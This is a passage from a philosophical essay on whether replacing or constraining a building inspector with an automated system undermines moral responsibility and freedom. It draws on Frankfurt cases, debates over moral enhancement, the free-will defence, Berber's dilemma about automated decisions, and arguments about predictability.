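This answer works for praise, but blame is harder. Suppose Black wants the unsafe flats to pass and is ready to force the inspector's decision, but she takes the developer's money and passes them without his help. Frankfurt would blame her as much as if Black had never existed. Yet she could not have done anything else. If ought implies can, it is false that she ought to have done otherwise, and we need to explain what she is to blame for. A defender of Frankfurt could say we blame her for her motives, or could reject "ought implies can". The problem doesn't arise for an inspector who fails the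 building when a mechanism would have stopped her passing it, because she ought to fail it and can. Since premise 2 is about acting well, the argument against replacing her depends on praise, where Frankfurt's position is stronger.

### The sign that Black needs

Black has to know what Jones will decide before Jones decides it. Frankfurt suggests that Jones's face might always twitch before he chooses one option and never before he chooses the other. From the 1980s onwards, Robert Kane, David Widerker and others developed this detail into what many regard as the strongest objection to Frankfurt's argument.

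*Fischer against the Dilemma Defense* (2012) explains the objection with an example from the philosopher John Martin Fischer. Black has put a chip in Jones's brain to make sure he votes for Obama rather than McCain. Jones furrows his left brow shortly before deciding to vote for a Democrat. Black sees this and relaxes, and Jones votes for Obama by his own decision. The difficulty is explaining how the furrowed brow is connected to the decision.

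If the furrowed brow is only a reliable sign of what Jones will decide, he could furrow it and still begin to decide on McCain. He then has an alternative, and a defender of the principle can say that this is why he is responsible. If the furrowed brow and the laws of nature together guarantee the decision, Jones's choice is causally determined. But many defenders of the principle are incompatibilists, who think nobody is responsible for a choice that earlier events determined, so Frankfurt can't assume that Jones is responsible when that is the point in dispute.

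David Hunt and Derk Pereboom answered by changing what Black looks for. Suppose that Jones cannot decide against Black's wishes unless he first has a certain thought, for example about Vienna, though having it doesn't settle what he will decide. Black's device intervenes if the thought occurs. In the actual case Jones never thinks of Vienna, and he chooses as Black wishes without anything having determined his choice. He did have an alternative, since he could have thought of Vienna, but it would be strange to say that this makes him responsible for his vote.

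Fischer tried to show that a deterministic example could also succeed. If Black knows that determinism is true and has seen Jones's left brow move, he can be certain that Jones will vote for Obama, and his device would intervene if the other brow moved instead. *Fischer against the Dilemma Defense* replies that this establishes only what Jones *will* do. To conclude that Jones *cannot* do otherwise, Fischer would have to assume that determinism removes alternatives, a question he had promised to leave open. The reply seems correct, but it does little to weaken Frankfurt's argument, because the same paper allows that Fischer's example is unnecessary if the Vienna example works.

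The Vienna example is the better answer, though a device built that way would be a poor safeguard. Suppose no inspector can decide to take a bribe without first imagining how she would spend the money. A device that intervened as soon as she imagined it would stop the corrupt inspectors, but it would also intervene on every inspector who briefly imagined spending the money and would then have refused it, replacing her honest decision with one the device produced.

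A city can let the inspector decide and sign the pass, and then stop the pass from taking effect, so it doesn't need to detect any such thought. She could have decided wrongly and acted on the decision, so even someone who accepts the principle of alternative possibilities can give her credit for deciding rightly. The God Machine could work similarly, since Persson and Savulescu allow it to act either just before a wrong decision or immediately after one. But if it acted after the decision, it would have to change the person's mind, whereas the city only has to cancel a permit.

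### Control without alternatives

In *Responsibility and Control* (1982), Fischer pointed out that accepting Frankfurt's examples doesn't settle whether a person can be responsible in a deterministic world, because determinism might threaten responsibility in some way other than by removing alternatives. In a 1998 book of the same title, he and Mark Ravizza set out an account of what responsibility requires.

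Fischer and Ravizza distinguish regulative control from guidance control. For example, a learner driver turns right in a car with dual controls. If she had tried to go anywhere else, the instructor would have steered the car to the right himself. She lacks regulative control because she can't change whether the car goes right, but she has guidance control because she is the one steering it. On their view, responsibility requires only guidance control.

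A person has guidance control over an act if the process that actually produced it was her own and responded to reasons. To test whether it responded to reasons, we keep that process fixed, ignore any standby device, and ask what would have happened if the reasons had been different. An inspector who fails a block of flats because its walls are weak would have passed it if the walls had been sound. An inspector who fails every building by one developer because she hates him would have failed a sound one too, so her decision doesn't respond to the reasons that matter here, though it might still respond to others.

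Fischer and Ravizza hold that people can be responsible without responding perfectly to reasons. Otherwise, nobody could be responsible for acting against her better judgement. The way a person decides must let her recognise reasons in a pattern that others can understand, but it need only be capable of leading her to act on a sufficient reason in some cases. For example, an inspector might know that a building's walls are weak but accept a bribe to approve it. If she would have refused had her own mother been moving in, her way of deciding can respond to reasons, and she is to blame for not acting on the ones she had.

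Fischer and Ravizza require that the process behind a decision be the agent's own because of manipulation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* presents as a problem for both Frankfurt and Fischer. Suppose the God Machine makes a greedy inspector care deeply about the residents instead of forcing her decision directly, and her new concern leads her to fail the building. Her decision responds to the right reasons, but the machine gave her that concern only a moment ago. Fischer and Ravizza can say that she has not yet made this way of deciding her own, which seems right on the first day. But if she lives with the concern for ten years, reflects on it and endorses it, it is much less clear why her refusals should still be attributed to the machine.

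### Power that nobody uses

Robert Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry* (2013), thinks the discussion of alternatives overlooks a political problem. He draws on Philip Pettit's account of freedom as non-domination, which holds that a person is unfree if someone else has the power to interfere with her as they please, even if they never use it. Pettit imagines a slave whose benevolent owner lets him live as he likes. The owner could still stop any of the slave's plans, so most people would say the slave isn't free. Sparrow argues that the God Machine dominates its subjects in the same way. The techniques that prevent murder could also control people's other motives, so he concludes that the machine takes away their freedom altogether, not just their freedom to do terrible things.

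This is a strong objection to the God Machine, but it gives little support to premise 2. A slave who shares his food with a neighbour deserves thanks, however much power his owner has over him. The domination wrongs him, but his generosity is still his own. Sparrow's conclusion also depends on how much the device could do. Whoever controls a machine that can rewrite any desire has enormous power, but they would have very little if it could only cancel permits for buildings with weak walls.

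Harris had also asked who would regulate, challenge or review such a machine, and Persson and Savulescu suggested that an elected assembly could do so regularly. The assembly would decide borderline cases, and might prohibit a permitted act if people began to commit it often. It could not change a permanent blacklist of acts, such as killing or torturing innocent people who have not consented, or a list of acts that are always permitted. If its members were about to change either list, the machine would interfere with their decision. Persson and Savulescu accept that this limits democracy, but reply that democracies make mistakes, citing Hitler's rise to power in 1933.

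Review by an assembly would reduce domination if the assembly has the final say in practice. The limits are harder to defend on Pettit's terms. Many constitutions also protect some rights from an ordinary majority, but they use courts and special voting rules, and legislators remain free to argue that the rules are wrong. Under this proposal, the machine could change the minds of the people who are supposed to control it, so they couldn't be sure that their approval of the permanent lists was genuine.

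For an inspector, the concern about domination partly supports having a check on her decisions, provided that she can see how it works and contest it when it is wrong. She exercises power on the city's behalf, and if she can sell a pass without anyone stopping her, the residents are at her mercy even if she is honest.

### The inspector's credit

Frankfurt's argument defends standby intervention well. The inspector reads the engineer's report, sees that the walls are weak and fails the building for that reason, while the mechanism does nothing. She is as responsible for her decision as she would have been before the city installed it, and the residents can still ask her to justify it. If she knows about the mechanism and refuses the bribe only because the pass would be worthless, she loses the credit because of her motive, not because she lacked an alternative.

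The defence doesn't cover cases where the mechanism acts. When it cancels a pass that she sold, she gets no credit for the building's failure, and the city can blame her for selling the pass. If it had changed her mind instead, as the God Machine might, the city would have got the right decision, but the decision would not have been hers.

Under full handover, the system fails the building without any decision by the inspector. Her case therefore differs from Frankfurt's example, in which Jones is responsible because he makes up his own mind and acts on it, without Black intervening. Fischer and Ravizza's account does not make her responsible either, because the process that produced the result was never hers. The city may still be able to justify full handover by the number of collapses it prevents, but it cannot use Frankfurt's argument to show that the inspector is still responsible for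 the decision.

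## Whether the freedom to do wrong is valuable in itself

Someone who stays in a locked room to comfort a sick friend can deserve thanks for staying and still have lost the freedom to leave. An inspector who fails an unsafe building may deserve full credit even if a device would have cancelled a pass, but the device may still have reduced her freedom. A defender of the argument against delegation can therefore claim that the freedom to do wrong is good in itself, instead of claiming that good conduct needs a bad alternative. That would support premise 1, but it would support premise 5 only if this freedom were so valuable that no reduction in harm could make up for losing it.

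### Milton and the free-will defence

John Milton famously defended this freedom in *Areopagitica* (1644), an attack on the English Parliament's order of the previous year that no book be published without a licence. "I cannot praise a fugitive and cloistered virtue," he wrote, meaning the virtue of people who have never had to face vice. He answered those who blamed God for letting Adam sin by saying that God gave Adam reason, and "reason is but choosing", so an Adam who couldn't choose would have been like the Adam in a puppet show. In *Paradise Lost* (1667), God says that he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall".

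Milton's attack on licensing does not fully support premise 1. He wanted readers to know about vice, but people can learn about vice from a book without being able to commit it. An inspector could understand exactly why a colleague might sell a pass even if no corrupt pass could ever take effect. Milton's remark about Adam supports the premise more strongly, because Adam could disobey.

Philosophers of religion have turned this thought into an argument. In 1955, J. L. Mackie argued that a wholly good and all-powerful God could not coexist with evil. Alvin Plantinga replied in 1974 with the free-will defence, which Cohen (2025) examines in *The opposition of omnibenevolence towards evil*. Plantinga calls people "significantly free" if they can choose between right and wrong.

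1. Other things being equal, a world of significantly free creatures who do more good than evil is better than a world with no free creatures.
2. If God caused these creatures to do only what is right, they would not be doing it freely.
3. To create creatures capable of moral good, God therefore has to create creatures capable of moral evil.
4. Some of them have done evil.
5. God could have prevented this only by removing the possibility of moral good.

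Mackie asked why God didn't create people who would always freely choose well. Plantinga answered that this may not have been possible, because God doesn't control what a free person would do in given circumstances, and perhaps every person God could have created would have gone wrong at least once.

John Hick offers a different defence in *Evil and the God of Love* (1966). He thinks God made human beings immature and placed them in a world of danger and temptation so that they could grow into good people. For Hick, goodness that people develop through their own choices is worth more than goodness they were created with. On this view, the freedom to do wrong is valuable mainly because it helps to form character. Many people die before they have developed very far, so Hick supposes that the process continues after death. If a city accepted a few building collapses so that its inspectors could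 develop character, it could not promise the residents who died that their own development would continue.

Both defences assume that God could not have given people this freedom and also had less evil, and that the freedom, or what comes of it, is worth the evil. Mackie had alleged a contradiction, so Plantinga only has to describe a possible situation in which God would be justified in allowing evil. But a city deciding whether to replace its inspectors needs to know whether the corresponding assumptions are true of its inspectors.

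Persson and Savulescu reject the first assumption for drugs and other treatments that strengthen moral motives. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), they argue that such treatments would leave our freedom intact whichever theory of free will is correct. If people can be free even though their choices are determined, a treatment would merely determine them to do, more often, what they think is good. If freedom requires that nothing fully determines a choice, then no treatment could fully determine it either. The reply is good when the treatment strengthens a motive the person already has. It doesn't help defend full handover, which takes away the inspector's decision without changing her motives.

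### Harris's freedom to fall

Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, used Milton's line to argue against such treatments. Persson and Savulescu had warned in 2008 that scientific progress was making it easier for a few people to kill millions, and had proposed making moral enhancement compulsory if anyone developed a safe and effective form. Harris replied that people often know what is good without doing it, and that freedom lies in the gap between the two. If a treatment closed this gap by making wrongdoing impossible, people could no longer choose to do good, and he thinks the ability to be good would then be worthless because there is "no virtue in doing what you must".

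Harris doesn't object to making people better. He approves of teaching children to imagine how their behaviour affects others, and he thinks education and changes in the law have greatly reduced racism. Laws give people reasons not to do wrong but leave them able to do it.

Harris's argument has two parts. His claim about virtue faces the difficulty raised by Frankfurt's example, because a person may be unable to avoid doing something and yet do it for her own good reasons. His other claim is that freedom is at least as precious as life, and he hopes that he would have the courage to choose it over survival. We can admire someone who would die rather than lose her freedom, but her choice doesn't show that residents should have to risk their lives to preserve an inspector's freedom to pass unsafe flats.

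### Doing wrong and choosing wrong

Jonathan Pugh, in *Moral Bio-Enhancement, Freedom, Value, And The Parity Principle*, finds two freedoms in Harris's writing, the freedom to *do* wrong and the freedom to *choose* it. He illustrates the difference with Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange* (1962), in which the state uses an aversion therapy called the Ludovico technique on a violent teenager named Alex. Afterwards, whenever Alex starts to form a violent intention, he feels too sick to carry it out. He has lost the freedom to do wrong, but he can still want to hurt people and set out to do it. Pugh then imagines a revised technique that removes Alex's freedom to choose wrong by changing his feelings so that he never decides on violence.

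Harris's critics interpret him differently. Savulescu and Persson take him to mean that moral enhancement would make it impossible to act immorally, while David DeGrazia takes him to mean that it would eliminate the freedom to choose to do wrong. Christoph Bublitz recognises both meanings. He thinks the freedom to carry out a murder counts for little, because we ought to stop a murderer if we can, but that interfering with people's ability to choose would be deeply troubling.

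If Bublitz is right, the city can protect the residents while reducing the inspector's freedom only a little. When it cancels an unsafe pass after she has signed it, it restricts what she can do but doesn't interfere with her choice. Handing the decision over entirely also leaves her ability to choose intact, since nobody tampers with her mind, but she can no longer use that ability to decide about this building.

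Harris would not accept the separation. He says that decisions that can't lead to action are barren. Pugh interprets this through Aristotle, who held that a good life consists in acting virtuously, not just in having a virtuous character. On this reading, the freedom to fall matters because people need it to live well, whether or not anyone praises them. This makes Harris's position more consistent than critics have usually taken it to be. But it also makes his argument depend on the claim that a good life requires the power to produce bad outcomes as well as good ones, which Aristotle's emphasis on activity doesn't establish.

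### Temptations that people disown

In *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, Thomas Douglas (2011) objects that some ways of making people morally better would make them freer. He imagines James, a judge who grew up among racists and knows that emotional reactions left over from his childhood incline him to recommend harsher sentences for African-American defendants. A drug that weakened these reactions would make it easier for James to do what he thinks is right, and it is hard to see what freedom to do wrong he would lose. Douglas allows that a treatment might reduce his own freedom if it gave him a powerful new desire to donate to charity, because that desire could constrain him from outside, much as the bias constrains James.

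People already manage their temptations without drugs. In another of Douglas's examples, a man who keeps cheating on his partners tells his friends that he has stopped going to a certain bar, so that he will be embarrassed if they see him there. Harris accepts this kind of strategy because it works through the man's own understanding of himself. But, as Pugh points out, James could take the drug for reasons he understands just as well.

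Michael Hauskeller, who defends the freedom to do wrong, thinks the difference may be one of time. In *Is It Desirable to Be Able to Do the Undesirable?* (2017), he observes that people who gradually change their characters can reconsider at every step, even if they end up unable to do certain things. He admits that he finds the difference hard to define clearly. Time would matter a great deal for an irreversible operation, but much less for a drug that James could stop taking next week.

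Douglas's argument applies only to temptations that people don't want to have. An inspector who is content to be greedy would not think a cure had freed him. The argument also does not support every way of eliminating bias. A tool that showed James how his sentences varied by race could help him judge as he wants to. Handing his cases to a system might also produce fairer sentences, but it would not make him freer.

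### Who pays for the freedom

Philosophers have paid more attention to whether moral enhancement threatens freedom than to how much harm we should accept to preserve that freedom. In *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, Specker, Focquaert and colleagues (2014) reviewed 85 articles. They listed 26 key articles for the argument that enhancement might threaten freedom, and only 11 for the argument that its advantages might justify the loss of freedom.

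Persson and Savulescu use a passage from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* to ask whether the freedom to do wrong is worth the harm it allows. Ivan Karamazov tells his brother about parents who systematically abused their little daughter. He has been told that without such things man could not have known good and evil. "Why should he know that diabolical good and ..." Ivan asks. Persson and Savulescu agree with him, and think that any good in the freedom to torture a child is vanishingly small compared with the harm to the child.

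A defender could reply that everyone has this freedom, including the child, and that everyone may be better off in a world of free people. But a child who dies at five has had little opportunity to benefit. Wrongdoing also destroys freedom, since residents who die in a collapsed building can no longer choose anything. Pugh adds, about his Aristotelian version of Harris's argument, that living well requires things such as friends and health, which other people's crimes can take away. Anyone who values freedom or a flourishing life therefore has a reason to prevent the worst crimes, even if that takes away some of the criminal's freedom.

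Douglas adds that if we see someone about to commit murder, we should intervene. The obvious explanation is that the evil of the murder outweighs the value of the murderer's freedom to commit it. Religious believers may say that God has reasons for not intervening that a bystander lacks. That may save the free-will defence, but a city that could prevent a collapse is in the bystander's position and needs some other excuse for doing nothing.

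Existing institutions create another problem for premise 5. Prisons take away much of inmates' freedom to commit crimes, and some countries detain offenders beyond their sentences because they are likely to offend again. In the 1970s, a naval correctional unit painted its holding cells a shade of pink that was supposed to reduce aggression. Pugh argues that such practices leave Harris and his allies with a dilemma. If the freedom to do wrong is only moderately valuable, preventing serious harm can outweigh it. If it is too valuable ever to give up, we have to condemn practices that seem acceptable. For example, a city might move inspectors between districts so that no developer gets to know them well. Premise 5 implies that this would be a mistake if it removed the inspectors' opportunities to refuse bribes, however many bad buildings it prevented.

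### Whether worse options make a choice better

Even if nobody would suffer, the freedom to do wrong might be worth a little for its own sake. Cohen offers a way to test this. You give a friend your spare ticket to a rugby match, but your decision is determined and, Cohen assumes, therefore not free. Adding one more option would make it free. That option could be to keep the ticket from everyone, which would be wrong, or to give it to a different friend, which would be just as good. Cohen calls the choice between friends morally innocent. You are the source of your action in either case, and it is hard to see why your gift would be worth more because you could have behaved badly.

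Richard Swinburne, another defender of free will as a justification for evil, holds that a choice is better when the options include wrongdoing, and better still when they range from the very good to the very wrong. Cohen replies that we should then regret being unable to do worse things than we can now. Human beings cannot kill each other by wishing it, for example, but a good person has no reason to feel deprived by this.

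Morriston (2000), in *What is so good about moral freedom?*, describes a similar difficulty in the views of many Christian philosophers, who value people's freedom to choose between good and evil but hold that God is essentially good and cannot choose evil. This freedom can hardly be good for every being to have if the best possible being lacks it. One reply is that humans, unlike God, need it to be responsible. But then the freedom is valuable for the sake of responsibility, and it loses that value if people can be responsible without it.

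Plantinga could say that praise is what matters, and that people deserve it only when they could have done wrong. Cohen answers with the distinction between attributability and accountability. When you choose which friend gets your ticket, the gift is attributable to you and can reflect well on you, even though neither choice would have been wrong. Praise for meeting a moral demand may be worth more, but Plantinga would have to show that no amount of praise for choices like this one could make up for its absence.

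Cohen also considers a simpler reply, that we praise people for doing more than they have to, such as helping two people when they could permissibly help only one. He concludes that this reply fails against Plantinga, because perhaps nobody God could have created would ever have chosen the more generous option. A city doesn't have this problem, since some of its inspectors plainly do more than they must. An inspector who could no longer pass unsafe buildings might still earn credit by staying late to help a developer find an affordable way to strengthen the walls.

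We can therefore value the inspector's discretion without valuing her power to abuse it. In practice, giving her one often means giving her the other, because it is hard to write rules that allow every good decision and prevent every bad one. That is a reason to tolerate some power to do wrong, but it weakens as safeguards become more precise.

### Little Alex

These arguments make it look implausible that the freedom to do wrong is valuable in itself, but Hauskeller defends that view. In Burgess's novel, the prison chaplain wonders whether a man who chooses to be bad might be better than a man who has goodness imposed on him. Hauskeller accepts the paradoxical-sounding implication that the bad can sometimes be better than the good. His example has become known as the Little Alex problem. Many readers find Alex disturbing after his treatment, although he no longer hurts anyone, and this seems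 to show that his freedom was worth something even when he used it for violence.

In *Moral Enhancement and Moral Freedom* (2018), John Danaher argues that Hauskeller wrongly treats moral freedom as an intrinsic good. Danaher thinks it is more likely to be an "axiological catalyst", which makes good acts better and bad acts worse. A kind act is better if the person chose it freely than if a hypnotist made her do it. But someone who burns down a house freely does something worse than someone who does it while sleepwalking. If freedom had a fixed positive value, it would be one good thing about the arson, which seems wrong.

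This view makes the value of the inspectors' freedom depend on how they use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest decision is worth 1, a corrupt decision is worth −20, and acting freely doubles both values. Out of 100 decisions, an office that makes one corrupt decision scores 2 × (99 − 20) = 158, and an office that makes five scores 2 × (95 − 100) = −10. A system that gets all 100 right, without anyone freely choosing the result, scores 100. On these figures, the city should keep the first office and replace the second. But if a corrupt pass could kill several families, −20 is far too small a penalty. At −1,000, the first office's single corrupt decision would bring its score down to −1,802.

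Danaher's view thus preserves part of premise 1, since the free decisions of honest inspectors can be worth more than correct decisions by a system. It doesn't support premise 5, because the value of freedom falls as corruption or the stakes increase, which is also when the city has most reason to use the system. Plantinga's statement of the free-will defence includes a similar condition, because it compares a world without freedom to one in which free creatures do more good than evil.

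Hauskeller could reply that the value lies in having the capacity to choose, however people use it. Cohen also distinguishes the value of possessing freedom from the value of acting freely. This reply would explain why Alex loses something valuable even though he used his freedom badly. But it weakens the objection to replacing the inspector, because she keeps the capacity when the city takes over one kind of decision. If the value lies in using the capacity, she does lose something, but then it matters whether she would have used it well.

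Alex's treatment is also disturbing because it leaves him unable to defend himself, makes him sick when he hears Beethoven, and lets other people decide how he will react. According to Pugh, Hauskeller's deeper objection to moral enhancement is that it lets some people engineer the thoughts and feelings of others, and so turns human beings into means to the end of morality. This is a serious objection to conditioning an inspector so that bribes make her ill, but it doesn't apply to a city that leaves her mind alone and gives the decision to a system.

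### Berber's dilemma

In 2023, the philosopher Andrea Berber argued that automated decision-making could present humanity with the choice that God faces in the free-will defence. Her argument concerns decisions that can seriously affect people's lives, health or rights, and we can set it out in five steps.

1. Automated systems may come to make such decisions with less harm than people do. They already make fewer errors than people in some medical tasks, such as looking for signs of cancer in scans.
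2. People who rely on these systems will tend to accept the results without weighing the reasons, and will not think of themselves as responsible. In those matters, they will have stopped acting as moral agents.
3. Humanity may therefore have to choose between preventing more harm and continuing to exercise its moral agency.
4. According to the free-will defence, God faced a choice of this kind and preferred free creatures, despite the evil they would do.
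5. We therefore have to decide whether human moral agency is valuable enough to justify the harm that comes with it.

Berber doesn't say which option we should choose. Her third step would be false if people could use a system's advice and still think for themselves. She considers this possibility but doubts that it would always work. For example, if a doctor has to check every diagnosis, patients may lose the benefit of a fast system. She also allows the answer to vary between areas of life, which makes her position more moderate than premise 5.

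She recognises that delegation differs from a world without free will because people could take back the decisions they had delegated, but she argues that the consequences would be the same if they never did. This may be true of the amount of harm, but there is still a moral difference, because people in a world that God had determined would never have chosen to live that way. A city council that hands over inspections makes a choice, for which voters can blame it, and so does every later council that keeps the system. The council exercises moral agency even if the inspector no longer does. Being able to reverse the decision would matter much less if, after thirty years, no one in the city knew how to inspect a building.

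The comparison with God also exaggerates how much is at stake. Plantinga compares worlds with free creatures to worlds without them. The city is deciding whether to take one kind of decision away from people who will still make thousands of others. Someone could believe that free will is worth all the crime in history and still think that an inspector's opportunity to take bribes is worth nothing. To apply the free-will defence here, Berber needs the same further premise as other opponents of delegation, that delegation will spread much further or that these decisions are special.

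Berber herself points out that legal systems already stop us from punishing those who have wronged us, because we are poor judges in our own disputes. We accept this and even regard it as an achievement of civilisation. If an injured person has no right to decide her attacker's punishment, it is hard to see why an inspector should have a right to decide about other people's homes. The inspector holds that power on the residents' behalf, and they never gave her permission to sell it.

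But courts differ from automated systems in ways that limit the comparison. People can break laws, as Persson and Savulescu note, so someone who loses a case can still defy the court. Judges are also moral agents, who can consider what each side deserves and explain their decisions. Neighbours who take a dispute to court transfer the decision to another person, much as the residents do when they rely on the inspector, whereas a city that hands inspections to an automated system transfers it to something that is not a person.

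## Whether being predictable takes away freedom

Residents trust an inspector because they expect her to refuse bribes. According to premise 3, a person can use the capacity to act well only if others cannot foresee the choice, so foreseeing her refusal would mean that she is not using that capacity. This sounds odd when a colleague of twenty years predicts her choice, but more plausible when we imagine a machine that is never wrong. Systems that predict what people will do are getting better.

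Five things could be worrying us. Determinism might be true. A choice might be predictable in principle, meaning that some physically possible observer could work out what it will be, or at least its probabilities. Somebody might predict it. They might tell the person what they predicted. And they might use the prediction against her, for example by offering money only to inspectors likely to take it. Using forecasts to steer people raises problems of its own, so we can leave it aside until we know whether the other four do any harm by themselves.

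### Determinism without forecasts

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson sets out the best-known argument that determinism rules out free will, which comes from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen. If determinism is true, the state of the universe in the time of the dinosaurs settled what the inspector does today. She can't alter that state, so it seems she can't alter what she does. The argument doesn't depend on anyone knowing or predicting what she will do.

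Forecasting doesn't require determinism either. Physicists can't tell when a particular radioactive atom will decay, but they can predict almost exactly what fraction of a large sample will have decayed after an hour.

Aaronson thinks that determinism by itself has too little content to threaten anyone's freedom. A religious person could claim that a book only God can read lists every future event, and no observation could count against that claim. Aaronson is troubled instead by the possibility that somebody could build a physical machine to predict us.

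### Aaronson's machine

Suppose a machine predicts all of Alice's future choices, and she can read the forecasts only afterwards, to check that they were right. Where physics leaves a choice to chance, the machine only has to give the correct probabilities. Aaronson rejects what he calls "strong compatibilism", the belief that Alice could have free will even if this machine existed. He accepts "weak compatibilism", the belief that she could have free will in a universe that runs on impersonal laws, but not necessarily in one where somebody could build the machine.

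He gives two main reasons. If an outsider could predict everything a system does, in practice as well as in principle, we would fully understand how it works, and he doesn't see why we would still say it had free will. He also can't find any practical difference between a perfect predictor of you and a second copy of you. If both respond to every situation as you would, it is unclear why one is you and the other only a model. Copies lead to puzzles about what a rational person should expect and choose, such as Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts money in boxes based on which ones it predicts you will open.

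Adding randomness to a predictable system would not give it free will. Aaronson imagines a robot that uses decaying atoms as a source of random numbers. If its makers replaced the atoms with a program that imitates them, it would be strange to say that they had taken away the robot's free will. He therefore looks for a stronger kind of unpredictability, which he calls "Knightian" after the economist Frank Knight, in which we have no reliable way to assign probabilities. Almost any reasonable person would put the chance that the last digit of a stock index will be even in three weeks' time at 50%, but reasonable people don't agree in this way on the chance that humans will contact an alien civilisation within 500 years.

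Human choices might be unpredictable in the Knightian sense if the brain amplifies microscopic details of its surroundings. A predictor would have to know those details, but quantum mechanics rules out copying an unknown quantum state perfectly. Aaronson considers it an open scientific question whether brains work like this, and he says he is sceptical of the larger picture he builds on the idea.

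Even if Aaronson is right, his argument supports only a much weaker version of premise 3. He points out that people have always been somewhat predictable, since otherwise advertisers would have nothing to exploit and nobody could have a stable character. A forecast that is right 99% of the time might threaten freedom, unlike one that is right 51% of the time, and he asks whether it does better than his grandmother could. The inspector's old colleague is in the grandmother's position. Aaronson thinks free will is incompatible with a complete and checkable forecast of everything a person does.

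The usual reply is that the person still makes the choice, even if a machine has predicted it. Suppose the machine predicts on Monday that the inspector will refuse a bribe on Friday. On Friday she reads the engineer's report, sees that the walls are weak and refuses. If someone had unplugged the machine on Sunday, she would have refused for the same reason. Frankfurt's Black was ready to interfere with Jones, but this machine wouldn't interfere, whatever she decided. Aaronson knows that many people would call their actions free as long as "they themselves chose" what the computer predicted. He doesn't try to refute them in detail, and claims only that unpredictability has *something* to do with free will.

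His point about understanding how a system works also depends on what we would learn. We would withdraw our praise for the inspector's refusal if the full explanation were a tumour pressing on her brain. But the explanation might be that she noticed the weak walls and cared about the people who would live behind them. The philosopher Eddy Nahmias (2015) makes a similar point in *Scientific American*. He describes lying awake and considering different ways to begin his article while neurons fired in his head, and says this neural activity explains why he has free will. On this view, a scientist who predicts his decision from his brain activity is observing him as he makes up his mind.

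The same reply works if the machine predicts the inspector by running a detailed copy of her. The copy gives the right answer because it weighs the money against the walls as she does. Using a copy may raise hard questions about which of them she is, but it doesn't show that nobody weighed anything.

It is also unclear what Knightian uncertainty would add. Suppose the inspector's decision depended on a microscopic detail that no one could measure, so that experts could never agree on the odds of her taking the money. She would have no more control over her decision than before, and the residents would have good reason to want a different inspector. Aaronson can reply that he considers unpredictability necessary for free will but not sufficient. He would still need a reason to think it is necessary, and the way we judge reliable people suggests that it isn't.

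### The reliable inspector

The inspector's colleague would bet a month's salary that she will turn the developer down. When she does, nobody thinks less of her because he predicted it, and most of us would give her more credit than an inspector whose colleagues had no idea what he would do. If that second inspector refused, we would be relieved, but his refusal would tell us less about him. If premise 3 were true, people would lose the ability to act well as their characters became firmer, and they could best keep it by behaving erratically.

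A defender could say that the inspector used the capacity years ago, when her character was still forming and nobody could tell how she would turn out. Her predictable refusals today would get their value from those early choices. This reply gives up premise 3 as it stands, since it allows a foreseeable act to deserve credit. It also makes her credit depend on how little her parents and teachers knew about her, which seems irrelevant.

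In a reply to Harris, *Would Moral Enhancement Limit Freedom?*, Diéguez and Véliz (2017) argue that someone with a good moral education, for whom serious wrongdoing is only a remote option, is no less free than an evildoer. Homicide has become much rarer in Europe over the past few centuries, partly because of better schooling, living standards and laws. It would be absurd to conclude that Europeans have become less free because the average person is now less likely to kill someone.

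They also imagine Jane, who has a dollar to spend in a shop with 99 items and buys a chocolate. In another world, the shop has a hundredth item, a bag of rat poison, but Jane has no rats and buys the same chocolate. She is no freer in the second shop. Although anyone can use money, a bribe on those terms is as useless to an inspector who would never endanger the residents as the poison is to Jane. An observer can safely predict that the inspector will refuse it.

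Being predictable in one respect also leaves other choices open. Diéguez and Véliz suggest that a morally sensitive person may notice options that others miss. Someone who hates a rival might see no choice except to leave town or kill him, but if she hated him less, she might think of making amends. Similarly, the colleague may be certain that the inspector won't pass the flats, but have no idea whether she will report the developer, suggest a cheaper way to strengthen the walls, or both. Diéguez and Véliz seem to share some of Aaronson's unease about total prediction, since they assure readers that acceptable enhancements would not make people "completely predictable", but their argument about noticing more options doesn't depend on that assurance.

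### A choice for some libertarians

Some theories of free will are hard to reconcile with the claim that a reliable person acts freely. Philosophical libertarians believe that people have free will and that determinism would rule it out. In *Can Self-Determined Actions Be Predictable?*, Pundik (2019) argues that the libertarian Robert Lockie has to choose between freedom and predictability.

Pundik takes his example from Daniel Dennett, who said he could not torture an innocent person for a small sum of money, which Pundik sets at $10. Dennett and Lockie both regard the refusal as free. It is also extremely easy to predict. Pundik says he could walk into a class of about 150 students he had never met and know that none of them would do it. He then asks what could justify this prediction.

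1. A forecast needs a causal generalisation behind it. The number of people who drown in swimming pools has risen and fallen with the number of films Nicolas Cage appeared in, but nobody should use one to predict the other.
2. The students' moral nature might cause them to refuse. Lockie can't say this, because he holds that persons determine their choices and parts of persons don't.
3. Their reasons might cause them to refuse, but Lockie denies that reasons are causes.
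4. There might be an objective probability of refusing, like an atom's chance of decaying. Lockie thinks that a chance of this kind would interfere with a person's control.
5. That leaves each student as a whole person. But Lockie thinks each person is unique and not subject to natural law, so what we know about other people tells us nothing about this one.
6. Lockie must therefore give up either the claim that the refusal is free or the claim that we can foresee it.

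Pundik exempts from the dilemma forecasts that rest on a person's own earlier free acts. So the colleague who has watched the inspector refuse bribes for twenty years can still make his forecast. The argument casts doubt only on a stranger's confidence that she won't endanger the residents for a $10 bribe.

Pundik himself would give up the idea that foreseeable actions can be free. He says that a person who could not have tortured anyone for $10 was not free and seems to him to deserve no praise. He believes that an advantage of this kind of theory is that it explains why criminal courts distrust predictive evidence. For example, prosecutors can't use the fact that many people in a man's neighbourhood commit gun crimes to help convict him of one. According to Pundik, a court that drew this inference would be assuming that something about the neighbourhood, which the man doesn't control, caused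 his conduct, but to convict him it must assume that he acted freely. Pundik imagines a patient, Richard, whose exposure to radiation has given him blotches on his skin and an irresistible urge to attack people. The blotches are a good reason for a hospital to restrain him. But if a court used them to prove that he had committed an earlier assault, it would also prove that he couldn't help it.

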